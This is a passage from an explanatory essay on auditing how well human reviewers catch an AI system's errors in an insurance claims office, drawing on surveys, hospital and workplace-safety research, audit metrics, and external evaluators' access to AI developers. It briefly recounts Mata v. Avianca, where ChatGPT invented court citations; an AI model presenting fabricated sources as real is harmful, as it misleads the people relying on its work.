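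A survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT incidents, gives a higher minimum. Digital Today reports that 86% of respondents said their organisation had an AI policy and 44% had used AI tools to avoid constraints in approved work software. At least 30% must therefore be in both groups, although avoiding a software constraint does not always break the policy.

Managers sometimes support the use of AI tools that their firm has not approved. Cybernews, a website that covers and reviews security products, surveyed 1,003 American workers in August 2025. According to MarketingProfs, 59% said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved, and 57% said their direct manager knew about this and supported it. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools. Where managers support unapproved tools, an assessor who read only the list of approved ones would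 misunderstand what the employer allows in practice.

Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, asked more than 1,000 American workers how often they check AI output. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports that 35% checked it rarely or only occasionally. The standards body BSI, which sells certification, polled 1,287 business leaders for *Human by Design* (2026). The leaders reported high confidence in staff training, but BSI acknowledges that it did not ask employees, who might have disagreed. The report also cites related BSI research in which only 38% of organisations had an AI governance programme.

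All these figures are self-reported, and most of the sponsors sell products or services that a worried employer might buy. Respondents may also understate behaviour that could get them into trouble. Most were probably not overseers in the sense used here, since sending an AI-written email without rereading it is different from reviewing a refusal and approving it unread. The surveys make it plausible that practice often differs from policy, but they do not measure how many consequential errors get through.

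Company disclosures show a similar gap between statements and records. Dotan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 76% of large companies reported ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy on AI in 2022. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% keeping an incident log. Some companies may keep logs without disclosing them, so the true gap could be smaller.

### Accredited hospitals

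Older fields offer better tests of whether organisational ratings predict results, because researchers there can compare the ratings with deaths and injuries.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had reviewed instead. Among patients aged 65 or over with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others. The difference did not meet the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. For six common types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical patients (22.4% compared with 23.2%).

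Accreditation was therefore a poor guide to which hospital was safer. But both groups had some outside review, so the study does not show that inspection is useless, or how a hospital would perform without any outside review.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) found that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff work differently when inspectors are watching. If the same happens in claims offices, a rating based on one visit will be slightly too favourable.

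### Safety climate and certified workplaces

Questionnaires about safety climate have a better record. Safety climate is employees' shared sense of how much their organisation really values safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed. Because the people who do the work answer the questions, the results can reflect pressures such as quotas as well as written procedures.

In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled earlier research and estimated a correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, after correcting for measurement error. For individuals' own perceptions of the climate, the correlation was only −0.14. A correlation of −0.39 corresponds to about 15% of the variation in accidents and injuries, which is useful for a questionnaire but leaves most of it unexplained.

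A poor safety climate may partly be a result of injuries, since employees who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think less of their employer's commitment to safety. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Zohar (2000), in *A Group-Level Model of Safety Climate*, avoided this problem by measuring climate first, and found that it predicted minor injuries over the following five months in 53 work groups at one manufacturing company.

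Some evidence also favours certification. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a health and safety standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, applies to a management system. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, so a certificate was a sign of safety even before certification had any effect. The researchers estimated that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

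Certification had less effect on safety when it was designed for another purpose. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) found that Californian firms that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, became more likely to report no injuries that qualified for compensation, but they found no evidence of a change in the firms' total injury costs. A general AI management certificate might similarly do less to improve catch rates than one designed around human oversight.

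The clearest causal evidence concerns inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries at these workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but did not. The inspectors visited the workplaces and could impose penalties, so the result is not evidence that self-assessment reduces injuries.

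Research on safety climate suggests an inexpensive addition to any maturity assessment of AI oversight. The regulator could ask all 40 reviewers, anonymously, whether people in the office feel free to override the AI and have time to check it. Their answers might predict the catch rate better than the policy does, but researchers would have to test this on oversight. Factory workers have a personal reason to notice poor safety because they could be injured, whereas a claims reviewer loses nothing when a customer's claim is wrongly refused.

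### Do AI maturity scores predict catch rates?

None of the AI instruments described above comes with a comparison between its scores and measured catch rates. The health-check researchers say their model does not predict outcomes, and they leave its main hypothesis for others to test. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated their levels, and they propose a study to do so. They also describe CLEAR, a framework that scores AI agents on cost, speed and reliability, among other things. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with 15 deployment managers' judgements of the agents' readiness, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This result is encouraging, but it concerns expert opinion of the agents rather than an organisation's ability to catch their errors.

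Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, do give figures for how much protection improves with maturity. Their five-level ladder concerns employees who use personal AI accounts at work, and it runs from a simple ban to continuous monitoring. They calculate the gap in enforceable protection at each level as

remaining gap = initial gap × (1 − 0.90 × share of controls in use)

The controls are seven families of security tools, such as software that stops confidential data from leaving the firm. A firm at level 3 uses three of them, which shrinks the gap by 39%, and a firm at level 5 uses all seven, which shrinks it by 90%. These percentages come from the formula, not from observing firms. Bello and Hastings acknowledge that the model shows the direction of an effect and not its measured size. Quoting the 90% without the formula would be misleading.

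A regulator could run the missing test by rating a sample of insurers for maturity, planting the same kinds of error in each firm's ordinary claims, and checking whether the higher-rated firms caught more. If ratings and catch rates had a correlation of 0.39, as strong as the relationship between group safety climate and accidents, a sample of about 50 firms would give an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming both were measured perfectly. If the maturity rating had a reliability of 0.5 and the catch rate 0.8, the observed correlation would fall to about 0.25, and the regulator would need about 130 firms for the same chance.

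A clear correlation between maturity scores and conduct might only reflect whom the firms hire. A regulator could still use the scores to decide which firms to inspect first. But an insurer deciding whether to pay for a higher maturity level would need to know whether raising a firm's score improves its conduct. That would require a trial in which the regulator helped a randomly chosen half of the firms improve their scores.

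## What an audit of AI oversight can establish, and who should answer for the result

Nobody has yet shown that a maturity score predicts how many AI errors an organisation catches, so an auditor who wants to know how many it catches needs more direct evidence. She can usually collect several kinds, and each supports a different claim.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
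| Policy documents | The insurer had a written rule on a given date | Whether anyone follows it |
| Workload records | Reviewers had an average of 90 seconds per claim | What they did in that time |
| Override logs | Who rejected which recommendations, and when | Whether they were right to |
| Seeded errors | The share of such errors that reviewers caught under the conditions of the test | Why they missed the rest, and how they do on other kinds of error |
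| Unaided tests | How well reviewers decide claims without the AI | Whether they notice the AI's mistakes at their usual pace |
| Interviews | What staff believe about their authority and workload | How often they act on those beliefs |
| Incident reviews | How a particular error got through | How common such errors are |

Incident reviews are especially easy to overrate because they start from errors that somebody noticed. A customer who has forgotten about an add-on will not complain when the insurer overlooks it, so an office could miss hundreds of add-ons and have few incidents to review. Manheim and Homewood also point out that firms have an incentive not to look hard for their own failures.

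### Why an override rate is hard to read

The override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers reject. The software records it automatically, and the EDPS checklist gives it as an example of an indicator that managers could track. It depends on three quantities:

override rate = eH + (1 − e)F

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, H is the share of those that reviewers catch, and F is the share of sound recommendations that reviewers reject. Three hypothetical offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50.

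| | AI wrong 10 times | AI wrong 50 times | AI wrong 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Highest possible catch rate | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Fewest sound recommendations overturned | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The same 5% override rate could come from perfect reviewers, from reviewers who overturn many good decisions, or from reviewers who let through at least three quarters of the errors. To tell these apart, the auditor has to find out how often the AI was wrong. If she rechecked only the overrides, she would learn how many were justified but nothing about the errors that reviewers approved.

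### Auditing the claims office

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple metric for cases where no better number exists:

share of errors remedied = coverage × detection × remediation

They leave the exact definitions open. For the claims office, coverage can mean the share of the AI's errors that reach a reviewer before the insurer acts on them. Detection is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and remediation is the share of caught errors that the insurer corrects in time.

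The auditor visits the office where the less careful half of the staff handle 80% of the claims. She finds from its logs that 80% of the AI's recommendations go to a reviewer and the insurer acts on the rest automatically. She spreads 200 seeded errors through the reviewers' queue for a month, and the reviewers catch 116 (58%). She then follows 100 real corrections and finds that 90 took effect before the customer received a decision. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.80 × 0.58 × 0.90 = 0.418, so the office remedies about 42% of errors.

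| What happens to 1,000 AI errors | Number |
|---|---|
| No reviewer sees them | 200 |
| A reviewer sees them but misses them | 336 |
| A reviewer catches them, but the correction comes too late | 46 |
| A reviewer catches them and the insurer puts them right in time | 418 |

The breakdown helps the insurer decide what to improve first. Raising detection by 10 percentage points would increase the total by about 7 points, compared with 5 for the same increase in coverage and nearly 5 for remediation.

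Sampling error in the two samples alone gives the 42% a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 47%. A bigger problem is that the logs show the share of outputs that reach a reviewer, whereas the formula uses the share of errors that do. For example, the AI might be wrong on 5% of claims overall. If the insurer sends the doubtful claims to reviewers, the AI might be wrong on 6% of those and only 1% of the others. Reviewers would then see 96% of the errors, and the office would remedy 50% of all errors. If the AI is instead wrong on 4% of the reviewed claims and 9% of the rest, reviewers would see 64% of the errors, and the office would remedy 33% of all errors. The auditor should therefore recheck some of the claims that no reviewer saw. She should also report false alarms separately, because the metric doesn't count them.

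### What the auditor may sign

These data would support three statements:

- "In September, 80% of the AI's recommendations went to a reviewer before the insurer acted on them."
- "Working under their usual quota, reviewers caught 116 of 200 seeded errors, or 58%."
- "If the AI was wrong equally often on reviewed and unreviewed claims, and real errors were as hard to catch as the seeded ones, the office put right about 42% of the AI's errors in time."

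The same data do not support these:

- "This firm's reviewers are competent."
- "Careless reviewers are the reason that most errors get through."
- "The insurer's oversight of AI is adequate."

The first of these fails because 58% is an average across the office, where half the reviewers catch 90% of errors and the other, busier half catch 50%. It would be just as wrong to sign a statement that the reviewers are incompetent. The busier half might do much better with fewer claims, and with two to eight seeded errors per person, the test was far too small to rate any individual.

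The audit does not show that reviewers were careless, because 246 of the 582 unremedied errors involved no miss by a reviewer, and the audit did not examine why reviewers missed the other 336. Judging whether oversight was "adequate" requires a standard, and the law sets no minimum catch rate. If the insurer and the regulator had agreed on a minimum of 70% in advance, the auditor could certify that this office fell short of it, but she still could not certify anything about the insurer's other offices.

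### Sampling real decisions

Seeded errors are artificial, so the auditor may also want to recheck real decisions. The EDPS gives 10% of the logs as an example sample size and recommends including different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. The auditor should draw the sample herself from the complete log, since the insurer might otherwise choose the files that make it look best.

If reviewers see 10,000 recommendations a month and the AI is wrong on 5% of them, a random 10% sample will contain about 50 errors, of which reviewers will have caught about 29. A catch rate based on 50 errors has a standard error of 7 percentage points, twice that of the test with 200 seeded errors, even though the auditor has to reread 1,000 claims.

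She may also overlook errors herself. If she notices only 80% of those that the reviewers missed, she will count 17 instead of 21 and report a catch rate of 63%. Manheim and Homewood note that further review can correct a reviewer's slips, but can't make up for a lack of the understanding needed to recognise a type of failure. Two auditors who have never heard of the burst-pipe add-on will both pass refusals made without considering it.

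### Staff who know about the test

Reviewers who expect a test may check more carefully than usual, as hospital staff seem to when inspectors visit. Auditors can partly detect this by comparing the software's logs from the audit with those from normal periods. Suppose reviewers opened 60% of files during the audit but normally open 40%. If they spot the same share of errors in the files they open, a catch rate of 58% during the audit corresponds to about 39% in an ordinary month.

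The insurer would do better to plant errors all year round and tell staff that it does so, but not when. The EDPS lists planted anomalies as an aid to attention as well as a test, so the testing may raise the catch rate. That is fine while the testing continues, but if the insurer stops after a good result, the result may no longer hold. Someone also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors affect a customer.

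### Repeating the audit after a model update

An audit result applies to the version of the AI that reviewers were checking at the time. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. Changes in use matter too. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that starts carrying children, even though its safety plan relies on a passenger who can take over.

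A repeat audit can produce a worse score even though customers are better off. Suppose 560 of every 1,000 errors are simple and 440 are hard, and reviewers catch 80% of the simple ones and 30% of the hard ones, which gives the 58% above. An update then cuts the simple errors to 110 and leaves all 440 hard ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 1,000 | 550 |
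| Detection | 58% | 40% |
| Errors remedied | 42% | 29% |
| Errors not remedied | 582 | 392 |

A regulator who looked only at the percentages would conclude that oversight had collapsed, even though a third fewer errors get through. The auditor should therefore report how many errors remain as well as the share the office remedies. She should also report a separate detection rate for each kind of error, which would show that nothing about the reviewers had changed.

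### Reading documents or working inside

How much an auditor can establish depends on what she is allowed to see. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI tried several access arrangements in autumn 2026. Their assessors study how a developer manages the risks of its own models, not how a reviewer checks a refusal, but the problem of access is much the same.

Some audits only review documents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. Reviewers in this position can check whether a company's conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but they have little chance of finding evidence it left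 out.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives a METR team "employee-like access" so that outsiders can understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls within them.

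An auditor with deeper access can reach a less favourable conclusion. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The two METR reviews covered different sections of the report, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of access.

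An assessor may see evidence that the public cannot. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much on trust. This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

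OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work with "scoped rules of access" and a right to explain the limits of that work publicly.

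| | METR's document review | METR inside Anthropic | Transluce inside OpenAI | Apollo Research inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal report | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Four months with selected models, records and staff |
| The company's power over publication | Veto, which it did not use | Redactions in set categories, but no veto | May request redactions; no results on internal-only models | May request redactions; restricts what assessors can publish from conversations with staff |

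In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

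The objection about chat and conversations seems right to methodical auditors in any field, because informal messages often contain what policy documents omit. If a claims manager writes, "We're 400 behind, just clear the queue," an auditor will learn of it only by reading the messages or talking freely to Joost.

The right to report such a conversation also matters. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research said it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI declined to attest. With the same power, the insurer would have most reason to withhold attestation from the most damaging interviews, so an auditor should at least insist on the right to disclose a refusal.

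### The argument that individual scores let employers blame staff

An insurer that learns its reviewers missed 336 of 1,000 errors may discipline them, even if they could have done little to catch more. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the system and its owners, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

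In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the policy scholar Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the checking these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies avoid responsibility for them. Green wanted government agencies to do three things before using an algorithm: show that it is appropriate, show that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, goes further and describes legal requirements for human oversight as a tool that managers use to distribute liability.

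Individual scores could make this worse by making the blame look objective. "Joost catches 50% of errors" sounds like a fact about Joost, even if he would catch 80% with more time and a better screen.

### The argument that institutional scores excuse negligence

Scoring only the institution has the opposite risk, because it can hide an individual's negligence. Suppose Ines approves refusals all afternoon without opening a file, although she has plenty of time and her colleagues open theirs. The office's score would not show that she was at fault, and telling the customers she wronged that the fault was systemic would give them little comfort.

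Professionals such as doctors and lawyers also have personal duties that they can't pass on to an employer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and stood by the citations after the other side and the court had questioned them. The judge held the lawyers responsible as well as their firm, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on all three jointly.

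Both arguments point to a real mistake, and an employer can avoid much of it by asking what other people would have done in the same position. The psychologist James Reason recommended this "substitution test" for accidents at work. Seeded errors make the test easy to apply. If 30 of the 40 reviewers miss the same planted error under a 90-second quota, Joost's miss is a reason to look at the quota. If 38 of them catch it and the log shows that Ines never opened the file, the insurer has good reason to ask her why. The EDPS checklist calls for "systemic reviews, not scapegoating" after failures, but such a review can still fairly conclude that one person was negligent.

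### Why liability does not follow capability

Liability for a failure of AI oversight depends on who had a duty to prevent the error and who ought to compensate the victim. Oversight capability helps to explain why the error got through, but whether that capability belongs to individuals or to organisations does not determine which of them should answer for the failure.

Many legal systems make employers liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The insurer may therefore have to pay for Ines's mistake, even though the skill she failed to use was entirely her own. Conversely, a reviewer who knowingly approves refusals without reading them may breach her contract, even in an office whose oversight depends almost entirely on second checks and good software.

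Data protection law also puts responsibility on the organisation. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) explain that the GDPR makes the data controller, here the insurer, responsible for complying with its principles and being able to demonstrate compliance. On their reading, human intervention is one means of meeting that duty and needs governance such as impact assessments to work, so the insurer cannot meet the duty by pointing to Joost.

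An organisation can even separate expertise from responsibility by design. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so it would be unfair to hold its members responsible for the grades, however much they knew.

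Power to prevent an error is a better guide to who should answer for it than capability is. In the audit above, whoever decided to process 20% of claims automatically should answer for the 200 errors that no reviewer saw, and whoever runs the corrections process should answer for the 46 errors that were corrected too late. Responsibility for the 336 errors that reviewers missed depends on the result of the substitution test.

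### Gaming

Once a score affects pay, jobs or a firm's licence, people have a reason to improve the score without improving the oversight. A reviewer who catches 58% of errors could raise her catch rate to 71% by randomly rejecting 30% of the recommendations she would otherwise approve, but many customers would then have sound recommendations rejected. Reviewers could also warn one another about planted errors.

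Managers have more options. They could relax the quota during the audit, suggest easy errors for the test, or give their best reviewers most of the work that month. An insurer judged on coverage could send every recommendation to a reviewer without hiring anyone. Coverage would then be 100%, but if the extra work reduced detection from 58% to 45%, the office would remedy 40.5% of errors, slightly fewer than before.

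Some schools and hospitals have distorted the results they were judged on. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated in *Rotten Apples* (2003) that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that hospitals and surgeons favoured healthier patients after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery. An insurance claims reviewer who can choose her own cases might likewise avoid difficult ones, such as subsidence claims.

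The insurer can make gaming harder by having an outsider write the planted errors, replacing those errors often, and always reporting false alarms alongside catches. It can also give reviewers less reason to cheat by responding to a poor individual score with practice and a second test rather than dismissal, which gives the insurer more accurate information about who needs help. This does little to change managers' incentives, which depend on what the regulator does with the office's score.

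### Limits on monitoring staff

An employer can use the same logs that help an auditor to watch its staff minute by minute. In Europe, a log that shows when Marta opened each file is personal data, so the GDPR requires the insurer to have a legal basis for collecting it, tell her about it, and keep no more than it needs. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that courts should consider whether an employer told staff about monitoring in advance and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' performance. Secret tests of named reviewers are therefore legally risky, which is another reason to tell reviewers that planted errors will appear, but not when.

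The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions about employees as well as customers. An insurer whose human reviewers help it comply with these rules for customers could still break them if its software dismissed every reviewer with a catch rate below 60%. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the €2.6 million fine that the Italian data protection authority imposed in 2021 on Foodinho, a delivery platform that used discriminatory algorithms to manage its riders. Among other violations, the authority found that the company had not taken the required safeguards for automated decisions. The AI Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so an AI system that scored the insurer's reviewers would itself need human oversight once the postponed rules apply.

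These limits restrict audits of institutions less than one might expect. The auditor doesn't need names to calculate that an office caught 116 of 200 errors. She needs only a code for each reader to find out whether two of them miss the same errors, and someone else should hold the key that links codes to names. Colleagues might still recognise a reviewer from the coded results, for example if only one person works on Sundays, so the auditor should publish results for groups large enough to hide individuals. The insurer does need names when it decides whom to train or discipline. It should tell reviewers beforehand which scores it will use for those decisions and let them challenge the results.
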